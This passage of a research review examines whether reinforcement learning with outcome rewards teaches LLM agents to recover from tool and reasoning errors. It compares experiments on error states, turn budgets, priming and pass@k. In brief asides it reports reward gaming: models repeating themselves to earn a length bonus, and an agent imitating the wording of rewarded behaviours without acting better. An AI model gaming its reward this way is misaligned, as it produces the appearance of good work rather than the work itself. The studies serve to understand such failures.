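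ZeroTIR, the method in *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), starts from Qwen2.5 models that have only been pretrained and rewards them for correct answers. The models learned to write and run Python without worked examples. On seven sets of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.0%, compared with 18.9% for a similar model trained on the same problems without code.

This is good evidence that outcome rewards can teach tool use, but weak evidence about recovery, because *Agent RL Scaling Law* counts how often the models used code, not how often they repaired it. Over 90% of the correct answers that used code ran it only once, so they can't have involved repairing a failed call. According to the paper, early attempts with several calls received low rewards because the code was bad, so the models learned to make one reliable call. In this case, training seems to have reduced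 the need for recovery more than it taught recovery.

In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 107 reasoning and planning tasks. In one example, the model had to rearrange stacks of blocks, and its first search program timed out after 60 seconds. The model attributed the timeout to an inefficient search method, switched to a better one, found a solution and wrote another program to check it.

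The models had already seen this kind of behavior in supervised training. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned them on 6,500 successful trajectories from GPT-4o, deliberately raising the share in which the model changed its strategy, for example by refining its code or switching between code and text. Reinforcement learning then used a reward based mostly on correct outcomes, with small adjustments for formatting and for taking more than six turns. Supervised training produced most of the average improvement of roughly 34 points, and reinforcement learning contributed about 9.

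The 2025 version, *R1-Code-Interpreter*, also reports how often the model wrote code to check an earlier answer before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o identified the trajectories with such checks, and their share rose substantially after training. These checks could expose a silent failure, but a model can also check an answer that was already right, and the count doesn't show what the model did when a check failed.

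### The same errors, before and after training

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared recovery before and after training by placing both models in identical situations. If each model were tested on its own runs, it would face only the errors it made itself. A trained model that no longer made the easy mistakes would then face mostly hard ones, and could look worse at recovery even though it had improved.

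They trained Qwen3-4B using GRPO and an outcome reward. For the closest comparison they chose two tasks in which they could also score single steps:

- In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, one move per turn. The rules are fixed and known, so a program can calculate the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play in the remaining turns.
- In DeepCoder-MT, an agent submits a program, reads the results of unit tests and submits a revision. The score of a step is the share of tests that the program passes.

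Zhu and colleagues collected situations from the middle of trajectories. Half came from the starting model's runs and half from the trained model's, which matters because a model might do better in situations that resemble its own runs. In each situation, both models received the same history and each proposed 16 next actions. The average score of a model's 16 actions measured the quality of its decision.

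In these ordinary situations, the trained model made the better choice less than half the time. Its average score was about the same as the starting model's or slightly lower.

The researchers then repeated the comparison just after an error. In FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept it if it left the agent farther from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, alter the program and kept the altered version if it passed fewer tests. They also let both models in the comparison continue from the same error states and counted how many tasks each completed.

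| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Error states where the trained model chose better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Tasks the starting model completed after an error | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Tasks the trained model completed after an error | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The completion rates alone are weak evidence of better recovery, because the trained model also completes more tasks when nobody injects an error, and Zhu and colleagues report no matching completion rates from ordinary states. The single-step scores are more informative because the trained model, judged in the same way, has an advantage after an error but not in ordinary states.

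Another possible explanation for the FrozenLake result is that training improved the model's moves from unusual positions in general. The best move on the grid depends on the agent's position and the turns left, not on how it got there, so an error state is just a worse position. DeepCoder-MT is closer to recovery in the everyday sense, because the agent has to repair a damaged program.

Zhu and colleagues also tested recovery from real tool-call errors, using 191 partial trajectories from the function-calling benchmark BFCL that each contained a failed call. The trained model had produced 91 of them and the starting model 100. Each model then took one action from each of the 191 points. The trained model corrected the error in 41.4% of cases (about 79) and the starting model in 27.2% (about 52). In one case, the trained model corrected the call by removing an argument that the tool didn't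 support.

If we treat the cases as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference is 5 to 24 points. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain. The trained model still failed to correct most of the errors on its next action. It might have recovered from some of them over several turns, which a test of one action can't measure.

The trained model's advantage also depended on how far a trajectory had progressed. In matched states, its choices were slightly worse than the starting model's early on and better later. This may be the same effect, since longer histories are more likely to contain mistakes. Outcome training also gives a model practice in continuing from its own long, imperfect histories.

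### When turns run short

Because repairs take extra turns, Zhu and colleagues also tested the models under different turn budgets on four benchmarks. In the fourth, InterCode-SQL, the model writes database queries and revises them after seeing the results. They gave each model eight attempts at a task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B with a quarter of the turn budget and with the full budget.

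| Benchmark (full budget) | Starting model, quarter | Trained model, quarter | Starting model, full | Trained model, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70 turns) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT (10 turns) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL (24 turns) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (10 turns) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

Training helped on every benchmark when the models had all their turns, but on none when they had only a quarter of them. The largest reversal was for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on DeepCoder-MT, where training raised the full-budget result from 56.8% to 66.5% but lowered the quarter-budget result from 42.8% to 31.5%. At half the budget, both trained models already outperformed their untrained versions on all four benchmarks.

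A short turn budget can make a task impossible, which would hide any difference between the models. Zhu and colleagues checked for this by calculating how many tasks a perfect agent could finish in the available turns. That number fell on FrozenLake and BFCL, but both models remained well below it. On DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL, an agent can submit a correct answer in a single turn, so the results there can't be explained by tasks becoming impossible.

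The prompt gave the total number of turns and the number left. Even with this information, the trained model on DeepCoder-MT did worse than the starting model when it had only two or three submissions.

*Agent RL Scaling Law* reports a similar pattern in mathematics. Agents trained with a limit of eight code calls benefited most from extra calls at test time, but when allowed only one call, they could be slightly worse than agents trained with a limit of two. This supports the link between training with many turns and depending on them, but the experiment compares training limits with each other and doesn't measure recovery.

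The result matters most for actions that can't be undone, because an agent that completes more tasks overall can still be a worse choice when the first action has to be right.

### Why single steps got worse

Zhu and colleagues scored the model repeatedly during training to find out when its ordinary decisions got worse, using a fixed set of 512 situations for FrozenLake and another 512 for DeepCoder-MT. On DeepCoder-MT, the outcome reward rose by 0.331 while the average score for a single step fell by 0.097. On FrozenLake, the outcome reward also rose while the average step score fell.

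The two-step model of the previous section only partly explains why first steps got worse here. In that model, better recovery weakens the pressure to avoid mistakes, which should make first steps improve slowly or level off rather than get worse.

The fixed situations may also have contributed, because they all came from the starting model's runs and may have become less familiar to the trained model as its behavior changed. That can't be the whole explanation, because the final comparison drew situations equally from both models and also showed no improvement. On DeepCoder-MT, the scoring may have contributed too. Writing a program that passes few tests can still be useful if the test results show what to change, but the step score doesn't count that information.

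Zhu and colleagues tested the role of the turn budget directly with a training method called BudgetMix. For each task, the method randomly picks one of ten turn budgets, ranging from 10% to 100% of the full budget. All 16 attempts in the group get the same budget, which the prompt includes, and an attempt that runs out of turns receives zero reward. The rest of the training stays the same.

When the turn budget is short, a poor first step often leads to failure, so the outcome reward again favors a good one. Longer budgets still let the model practice recovery. Under BudgetMix, the single-step score held steady or rose slightly while the outcome reward kept rising. Since only the budgets had changed, this is good evidence that allowing ample turns during training partly caused the decline in the single-step score.

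BudgetMix also removed the disadvantage under short budgets. With a quarter of the turns, Qwen3-4B scored 37.6% on FrozenLake and 38.1% on DeepCoder-MT, compared with 28.7% and 29.2% after ordinary training. Both BudgetMix scores were above the starting model's. Across both model sizes and three training algorithms, the average gain over ordinary training was 7.5 points at a quarter of the budget, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters. At the full budget, results were about equal or slightly better in most cases.

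Another possible remedy is to reward individual steps. On FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues could reward each move according to its exact value, which made the results depend much less on the budget. They also tried GiGPO, an algorithm that compares attempts that pass through the same state and assigns credit to the actions taken there. On FrozenLake, where attempts often cross the same squares, GiGPO improved decisions both in ordinary states and after errors.

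The benefit largely disappeared on more realistic tasks. Two attempts at a programming problem seldom produce the same program, so GiGPO has little to compare, and ordinary decisions on DeepCoder-MT again did not improve consistently. On BFCL with a quarter of the turns, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 3.4% with GiGPO, close to the starting model's 3.0%. The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, score each action during training, but its scores were not reliable enough to help consistently across tasks.

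### Plausible steps, unlikely trajectories

Zhu and colleagues investigated how a trained model can complete more tasks when most of its single decisions are no better than the starting model's. They examined the probabilities that the two models assign to recorded runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They first measured how surprising the trained model's actions were to the starting model, using negative log-likelihood, which is lower for more probable text. It averaged 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the starting model's own, and the two distributions overlapped substantially. The starting model might therefore also have written most of the trained model's individual commands.

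They then compared complete trajectories. For each turn *i*, they took the model's response *r*ᵢ and the preceding history *h*ᵢ, and added up the differences in log-probability:

LLR = Σᵢ [log π_RL(*r*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ) − log π_B(*r*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ)]

Here π_RL is the trained model and π_B the starting model. A positive total means the trajectory is more probable under the trained model. The total reached about 228 for the trained model's successful runs and 26 for the starting model's. Long responses could inflate such totals, so the researchers also compared pairs of runs with nearly equal token counts. A large gap remained on both Terminal-Bench and BFCL.

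Zhu and colleagues conclude that training may have made the model more reliable at combining plausible steps into a long sequence. For example, an agent that needs 20 sound decisions in a row succeeds about 1% of the time if it makes each one with a probability of 0.8, and about 12% of the time if that probability rises to 0.9.

The probabilities are weaker evidence than the error-state tests. The single-step measure covers only the action, while the trajectory measure also includes the written reasoning, so some of the difference may reflect a change in how the model writes its reasoning, with little effect on its actions. A model also tends to assign higher probability to its own output than another model would, so a positive total for the trained model's runs is unsurprising. Because the analysis pools all steps, it can't show that recoveries in particular became more likely.

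### How far the comparison reaches

In the error-state experiments, both models faced the same failures with the same prompts and turn limits, which is the main requirement for crediting the training with a difference in recovery. The experiments don't show that the outcome reward was essential, because reinforcement learning also gave the model many hours of practice in the environment. Supervised training on the successful trajectories from the same runs would have provided some of that practice without penalizing failures, so comparing the two methods would help separate the effect of the reward from that of practice.

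The models were also small, with 4 billion parameters in the central comparison of error states and up to 8 billion in the turn-budget tests. A larger model may already repair most simple errors before this training and so gain less from it, or it may learn to handle harder errors that a small model can't. The results from Qwen3-4B don't show which is more likely.

Within these sizes, the dependence on turns was fairly consistent, and it also appeared in InternVL3.5-8B on FrozenLake, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on DeepCoder-MT, and the Qwen3 models on Terminal-Bench. These tests come from the same research group, and because they measure task success under different budgets, they support the turn-budget result more than the claim about recovery.

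The tests were similar to the training environments. FrozenLake used new maps and InterCode-SQL used new questions, but the rules and feedback format were the same as in training. BFCL was a somewhat harder test because Zhu and colleagues trained the models on tool environments from another collection and used BFCL only for evaluation. The 14-point improvement in correcting failed calls therefore carried over to different tools, though still within ordinary function calling.

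The tests also covered a narrow range of errors. Zhu and colleagues describe the injected errors in FrozenLake and DeepCoder-MT as proxies. A random step in the wrong direction and a program damaged by another model may differ from an agent's own mistakes, which its earlier reasoning may still support. Neither resembles a service that times out or withdraws a tool. The failed calls on BFCL were real but loud, and none of the three tests examined silent failures.

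Finally, the starting models had probably received some training in recovery already. "Qwen3-4B" and "Qwen3-8B" most likely refer to versions trained to follow instructions and reason at length, because Alibaba gives the pretrained-only versions names ending in "Base". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had been trained on a larger model's reasoning. Zhu and colleagues call all of these "base" models, though the term often means a model that has only been pretrained. The starting Qwen3-4B corrected 27.2% of the failed BFCL calls before this round of training, and the comparison can't show where that ability came from.

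## Was the behaviour already in the model before reinforcement learning?

Some of the behaviour was already there, since pretrained models occasionally check and correct their own reasoning. Models that do this more often before reinforcement learning tend to gain more from it. Most of this evidence comes from maths problems and number puzzles solved without tools. The few studies of tool-using agents are less clear, because they either don't measure recovery or judge it only from what the model wrote.

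### Two models learn Countdown

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small pretrained models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, with a bonus of 0.1 for correct formatting. Both models trained for 250 steps with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm.

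Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen began to write much longer responses and get more of them right. It finished at about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached about 30%.

To find out why, Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviors in the models' written reasoning:

- Verification means checking an intermediate result.
- Backtracking means dropping an approach after finding that it doesn't work.
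- Subgoal setting means breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining means working from the target back to the given numbers.

Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than the small Llama did, and more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which seldom backtracked despite its size. Qwen's improvement during training coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while the small Llama showed little of either throughout. One would expect this if an outcome reward can strengthen only what the model already produces in successful attempts. But the two families also differ in their pretraining data and much else, so the comparison alone can't show that the behaviours caused Qwen's improvement.

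### Priming with right and wrong answers

Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the models' starting behavior directly. Before reinforcement learning, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play Countdown using prescribed behaviors, then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of its solutions, repeated five times. They prepared five such sets, all of which included backtracking, alone or with other behaviors. After this "priming", Llama improved at least as much as Qwen had under the same reinforcement learning.

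In two control conditions, the examples contained either no reasoning or placeholder text as long as the real reasoning. Llama reached only about 30–35% with these examples, so neither fine-tuning alone nor longer responses can explain the gain.

In another condition, every example showed the behaviors but ended in a wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as it had when primed with correct examples. The examples probably helped because the primed model more often abandoned a bad approach and tried another, and some of those attempts succeeded and earned a reward. They can't have helped by teaching correct solutions.

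Reinforcement learning then selected among the behaviors. When the examples contained all four, training increased backtracking and verification and reduced the other two.

In a last experiment, Gandhi and colleagues extended Llama's pretraining. Backtracking and verification were rare in 200,000 documents sampled from two collections of mathematical web text. They selected documents that contained these behaviors, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and trained Llama further on the result. This Llama then matched Qwen's improvement under reinforcement learning, while a Llama trained on documents with few of the behaviors did not. The rewriting prompt explicitly asked for the behaviors, so some of them may have come from the larger Qwen model rather than the web text.

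Together these experiments are strong evidence that a model's starting behaviour affects what it can learn from outcomes, but they don't show that a model without the behaviour can never find it. The reinforcement learning covered one game and sampled only four attempts per problem, so a rare behaviour had few chances to appear.

### Backtracking without worked examples

*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (Ye, Pham and colleagues, 2025) is an apparent counterexample. It reports that backtracking emerged in Llama-3.1-8B without any supervised examples of it. However, the researchers started from the instruction-tuned version of the model. When they rewarded only correct answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, the responses did not get longer and showed no backtracking. Backtracking appeared after they gave a fifth of the reward's weight to a term that favored longer responses.

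The result is still interesting because a bonus for length doesn't specifically reward looking for errors. In one geometry problem, the trained model derived a length of zero for a side of a rectangle, identified this as impossible, and returned to an earlier step to find the contradiction.

But Ye and colleagues measured response length in this comparison, and illustrated backtracking only with selected solutions. Responses can get longer without more backtracking, and they found that models often repeated themselves to get the bonus. In another of their examples, the model had the right answer to a probability question by step 7 but continued to step 23, reaching the same answer each time.

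Kuaishou's Kwaipilot team (2025), in *SRPO*, measured something closer to backtracking by counting responses that contained phrases such as "recheck", "another way", "wait", "but" and "maybe". They treated these phrases as signs of self-reflection, and found that they became more frequent as they trained a pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, mostly by rewarding correct outcomes. Responses also became longer, and a longer response is more likely to contain "but" whether or not the model is reconsidering its answer.

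In both papers, the result depended on the subject matter. When trained with only an outcome reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote longer responses in mathematics but not in programming. The Kwaipilot team's model likewise developed little explicit reasoning when trained only on code. Programming is closer to tool use than mathematics is, so self-correction that emerges in mathematics may not emerge in agents.

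### Self-correction after pretraining alone

If reinforcement learning only amplifies self-correction, models that have only been pretrained should already show some. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a pretrained model spontaneously self-reflected about 0.6% of the time when solving problems from MATH500, a subset of MATH. Even so, the model's internal activations differed between reflective and unreflective text.

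*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested whether models could correct planted errors. The models showed at least some ability to correct themselves in about 64% of task attempts, and they became better at pointing out errors as pretraining went on.

The two figures are so far apart because the lower one measures how often a model reflects without a particular reason to, while the higher one measures how it responds to a planted error. A failed tool call is more like the planted error, because the tool returns an error message. A model that almost never reflects unprompted might still repair a call after reading that message.

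*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reviews other work that found self-reflection in pretrained models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, where self-reflection alone did not raise accuracy. It also cites a report that self-verification emerged during reinforcement learning at the trillion-parameter scale, but notes that the report does not say how often the starting model already verified its own work. Without that rate, one can't tell whether training created the behavior or amplified it.

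### Pass@k and the case for amplification

Another way to look for amplification is to give the starting model more attempts. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts succeeded, the standard estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts succeeded. Pass@1 is 20%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain no success, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

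Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@*k* at a large *k* indicates whether the model can solve the problem at all. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 10% to 60%, pass@1 rises by 50 points, but pass@64 rises only from 99.9% to almost exactly 100%. If the starting model never solves the problem, its pass@*k* is zero for every *k*.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yue and colleagues (2025) used this measure on mathematics and found that the curves for models before and after reinforcement learning converged at large *k*. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, but had not added new ones. *Inherited, Not Invented* cites two more findings that support this conclusion. Sampling from the starting model can match the results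 of reinforcement learning, and training can amplify existing behaviors even when the rewards are spurious.

An agent may be able to recover from an error but rarely do so. If it repairs an error in 1% of attempts, it has a 47% chance of repairing that error at least once in 64 tries, so it would often succeed under pass@64. A user usually gets one try, so raising the rate from 1% to 90% would matter a great deal in practice, even if it counted as amplification of existing behaviour under a pass@*k* analysis.

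### Counting tool rounds as well as attempts

Zhai and colleagues argue that mathematics without tools is a poor guide to agents, because more attempts can't replace more interaction. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the director's name and then use it in a second search. If the agent can search only once, repeating the attempt doesn't help unless it already knows or guesses the answer. They therefore use Pass@(*k*, *T*), the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most *T* rounds of tool use.

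They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 HotpotQA questions, using a reward of 1 for an exactly matching answer. Half the questions needed two independent searches to compare two things, and the other half were "bridge" questions like the one about the director. They then gave each model 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems. If the task allowed searching, the model could search up to five times per attempt.

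| Test problems (100 of each) | Starting model solved | Trained model solved | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the trained model gained on the starting model as the number of attempts grew, which is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. The starting model was slightly ahead on a single attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%. The trained model overtook it at about four attempts and led by four percentage points at 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

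The numbers are too small to support that firmly. The trained model gained three mathematics problems and lost three even though its training contained no mathematics, so some gains and losses evidently happen by chance. If gains and losses on bridge questions were equally likely, a split of at least five to one in either direction would occur about 22% of the time. The starting model also has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts at a problem it solves in 1% of attempts on average, so it may have been able to solve some of the five "new" problems.

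The contrast with supervised training is clearer. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model on constructed expert trajectories for the same 200 questions, and it solved only 73 bridge questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the supervised model couldn't, while the supervised model solved one that the other couldn't. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the supervised model had learned to imitate one narrow way of searching. It produced about 15 different sequences of queries per problem, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't show how well supervised training would have worked with the starting model's own successful trajectories as examples.

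Zhai and colleagues explain their results as "reweighting", meaning that training shifts probability towards strategies that the starting model already had but seldom used successfully. This resembles Zhu and colleagues' finding that trained agents combine steps that were already plausible under the starting model. The explanation fits less well with the slight fall in single-attempt success, which should have risen if training favored the strategies that work.

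The dispute is also partly about definitions. A language model gives almost any text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve nearly everything. Which problems count as within its ability therefore depends on how many attempts the experimenter can run.

None of this measures recovery, because the search tool never failed and the same query always returned the same paragraphs. An equivalent test for recovery would give the starting model a history that ends in a failed call, sample many next actions, and check whether any of them corrects the call. Zhu and colleagues' starting model corrected over a quarter of failed calls with one sample each, and would probably have corrected more with 64. But showing what pretraining contributes would require testing a version of the model that had only been pretrained.

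### Priming search agents

Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, ran an experiment much like Gandhi and colleagues', but on agents that search the web. They used Gemini models to compare successful trajectories from Gemini 2.5 Flash with Qwen3-1.7B's failures on the same 500 questions. Four behaviours distinguished the successes: verifying information across sources, judging how authoritative a source is, adapting the search, and error recovery, which they define as recognizing and correcting earlier mistakes. In one case, the model identified an irrelevant name in its last query and planned to remove it.

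Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on Gemini's trajectories and then trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. The scores are averages over three web benchmarks.

| Trajectories used for fine-tuning | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Correct answers, any behavior | 20.0% |
| All four behaviors, any answer | 22.3% |
| All four behaviors, correct answers only | 23.6% |
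| All four behaviors, wrong answers only | 23.5% |

The last two rows show the Countdown result again with a real tool. But trajectories with all four behaviors were longer, averaging 6.8 steps compared with 3.9 for those chosen only for correct answers, and no control used placeholder steps, so some of the benefit may come from practice at searching for longer. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of error recovery, because it always appeared with the other three behaviors.

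Jin and colleagues also tested whether the model would develop the behaviors from outcome rewards without priming. The share of trajectories that showed error recovery fell from 39.7% to 11.2%, even though scores improved. At first sight, this is evidence against the claim that outcome training teaches recovery.

The measure, however, is a share of all trajectories, including those in which nothing went wrong, so it can fall when a model makes fewer mistakes. For example, a model that makes mistakes in 60% of its trajectories and corrects two thirds of them shows recovery in 40%. If it learns to make mistakes in only 12% and corrects nine tenths of those, it shows recovery in 11%, even though it has become better at correcting them. Gemini's trajectories fit this explanation, since error recovery appeared in 36.2% of a random sample of its web tasks but in only 28.0% of those with correct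 answers.

Fewer mistakes may be only part of the explanation. The share of trajectories in which Qwen judged its sources also fell, from 18.1% to 9.8%, and a model can judge its sources without having made a mistake. Training may have led the model to write down less of its reasoning. Zhu and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because it put both models in the same error states, where the trained model recovered more often.

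### A direction for backtracking

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the internals of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning model fine-tuned from it.

GPT-4o marked where the reasoning model backtracked in 300 traces. The same traces were then run through the pretrained model, and its activations, the numbers it computes internally, were recorded about 8 to 13 tokens before each of those points. Subtracting the average activation over all the traces left a direction associated with backtracking. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it write words such as "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the pretrained model's activations had no such effect.

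The direction did not work by directly raising the probability of "wait". The versions computed from the two models were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.74). Ward and colleagues infer that the pretrained model already represented something relevant to backtracking, and that the model learned to act on it only during fine-tuning.

The direction is at most one part of the mechanism, because it was often active when the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive. Ward and colleagues also studied only one model, which was trained to imitate written reasoning rather than through reinforcement learning, and they measured backtracking by counting words.

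### What a written trace can prove

Most of these studies judge self-correction from the text a model writes. That text, like ReTool's count of "oops" and "wait", doesn't show whether the next action was any better. When Jin and colleagues added a reward of 0.1 for each of the four behaviors that a trajectory displayed, error recovery appeared in 86.5% of trajectories, but the agent performed worse than with the outcome reward alone. They suspect that it had learned to imitate the wording of these behaviors.

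Models often express doubt without changing their answer, even when nobody rewards the doubt. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, examined three 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics and science questions, without tools. In 84–89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, typically several times. A word such as "wait" or "but" followed at least half of the proposals before the last one.

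Cheng and colleagues also found an internal direction linked to the model's stated confidence. Strengthening it after the model proposed an answer cut about four later proposals and 1,300 tokens per response on average, with little loss of accuracy. Much, but not all, of the rechecking was therefore unnecessary. In 11–16% of traces, the model later proposed a different answer, and this figure excludes any corrections it made while still working towards an answer.

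A model can also correct itself without saying so. Late in its Countdown training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried combinations until one worked. Counting such remarks would make it look as if the model was checking its work less.

Tool-calling agents are easier to study in this respect because their logs record what they did. An experimenter can compare a failed call with the next one to see whether the agent changed the call and whether the new call worked.

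When a model correctly diagnoses an error and then makes the correct repair, the diagnosis may not have led to the repair, because the tool's error message is also in the context and could have produced both. An experimenter could test this by deleting or altering the diagnosis, leaving the error message in place, and sampling the next call many times. If the model repaired the call about as often as before, the written diagnosis had little influence.

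Zhai and colleagues ran a related test on their search agents. They kept the queries and results from a successful trajectory, removed the written reasoning, and had either the starting model or the trained model write the final answer. When the searches came from the starting model, using the trained model to write the answer raised accuracy by 1.3 points, well within their estimated noise of 4 points.

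## What does teaching recovery directly add?

If outcome rewards were enough to teach recovery, adding explicit recovery lessons to the same training would make little difference. In the comparison that comes closest to being fair, these lessons raised scores by two or three points. Larger gains come from comparisons with models that had little chance to practice recovery, or from tests that contain the same kinds of errors as the training data.

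### Practicing on the model's own failed calls

To give a model more recoveries to learn from, *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* has it practice from its own failed calls:

1. The model receives a conversation and a list of tools, and writes eight candidate responses. A program compares each response with a correct call, and ordinary GRPO updates the model.
2. The program collects the responses that have an invalid format or don't fully match the correct call.
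3. It adds an error message to each one. Format errors get a standard message. For the rest, a simulator (a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B) writes the message after reading both the failed call and the correct one.
4. The model then writes a group of new responses to the conversation, which now ends with the failed call and the message. GRPO compares these responses with each other and updates the model again. The newest errors come first, so that the model practices on mistakes it still makes.

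If all eight attempts in the calendar example leave out the event's number, they score about the same, so the model learns little from them under plain GRPO. Fission-GRPO shows the model the error message and samples several repairs, some of which will probably work. *SENTINEL* (2026) also trains on an agent's failures, but uses them to generate new tasks, so the agent doesn't continue from the error.

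The main test was the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, which allows up to 20 retries per error. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 28.75% |
| Plain GRPO | 42.75% |
| Fission-GRPO, same generic message for every error | 44.00% |
| Fission-GRPO, simulated messages | 46.75% |

Among tasks with a failed call, the share that the model still completed (the recovery rate) rose by an average of 5.7 points. The baseline is apparently plain GRPO, because the accuracy gain reported alongside this figure starts from 42.75%. The rate of success without any error rose by 1.75 points. If that rate is a share of all tasks, better recovery accounts for only a little over half of the four-point gain in accuracy.

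Practice with the generic message added 1.25 points, and the simulated messages added another 2.75. The simulator has access to the correct call, so its messages could include information that is absent from plain GRPO training. Human annotators judged that 96 of 100 messages did not reveal the answer. However, the paper's example of an acceptable message is "parameter status expects value OPEN", which names the correct value.

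Fission-GRPO also performs extra updates, but these don't explain the gain. With 432 updates each, plain GRPO scored 41.75% and Fission-GRPO 46.75%. With 312 each, they scored 43.75% and 46.12%. Plain GRPO scored two points lower with more training, which suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance. Dr.GRPO, a GRPO variant and the strongest baseline, scored 44.88%, solving only 15 fewer of the 800 tasks than Fission-GRPO did at 46.75%.

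The improvement carried over to TAU-Bench and TAU2-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. On TAU-Bench, the 8B model scored 51.3% on retail tasks and 40% on airline tasks, compared with 39.1% and 36% for plain GRPO. It also beat plain GRPO in all three TAU2-Bench domains, though Dr.GRPO did better in two of them. The largest reported gain, 17.4 points, came from the 4B model on TAU-Bench retail. These scores measure success on whole tasks, so they don't show how much of the gain came from recovery.

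### What plain GRPO had practiced

The training data for these experiments came from about 2,000 complete trajectories written by Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers split these into single decisions and kept 630 after two other models checked them. For each decision, the model writes one response and the attempt ends. The reward combines scores for valid format, agreement with the correct call and suitable length. It is closer to a process reward than an outcome reward because it scores one decision rather than the finished task.

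Under plain GRPO, the model therefore never saw the result of its own faulty call or got a second try. Any recovery in its training data had to come from Claude's trajectories, which the researchers had selected for correctness. This is like stopping every attempt in the earlier toy model after the first step, which removes the incentive to learn recovery.

One example fits this explanation. A model had moved a file and later got an error because it looked in the old location. The version trained with plain GRPO guessed a new path, then invented an argument that the tool didn't have. The version trained with Fission-GRPO searched for the file and found it.

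The Fission-GRPO experiment shows that recovery practice helps a model that has had little or none. It doesn't support the paper's broader claim that standard reinforcement learning fails to teach recovery. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on complete multi-turn tasks without explicit recovery lessons, and it became better at correcting failed BFCL calls. A fair test of Fission-GRPO would add its recovery practice to that kind of training and keep the total number of model calls the same.

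### Learning to write a diagnosis

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, trained models to write a short diagnosis before correcting a call. They damaged correct tool-use conversations by putting calls in the wrong order, repeating a call, leaving out a necessary call, or corrupting the arguments. A language model wrote the error messages and diagnoses, and two annotators edited the diagnoses over 18 days. The resulting dataset, Tool-Reflection-Bench, has about 5,000 examples for training and 1,000 for testing.

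The reward measured how closely the diagnosis resembled the reference and whether the corrected calls matched the reference exactly. The table shows how often the models repaired the test errors in one attempt and in at least one of five attempts.

| Model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Five attempts, before | Five attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 26.4% |
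| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.4% | 9.3% | 8.0% | 11.4% |
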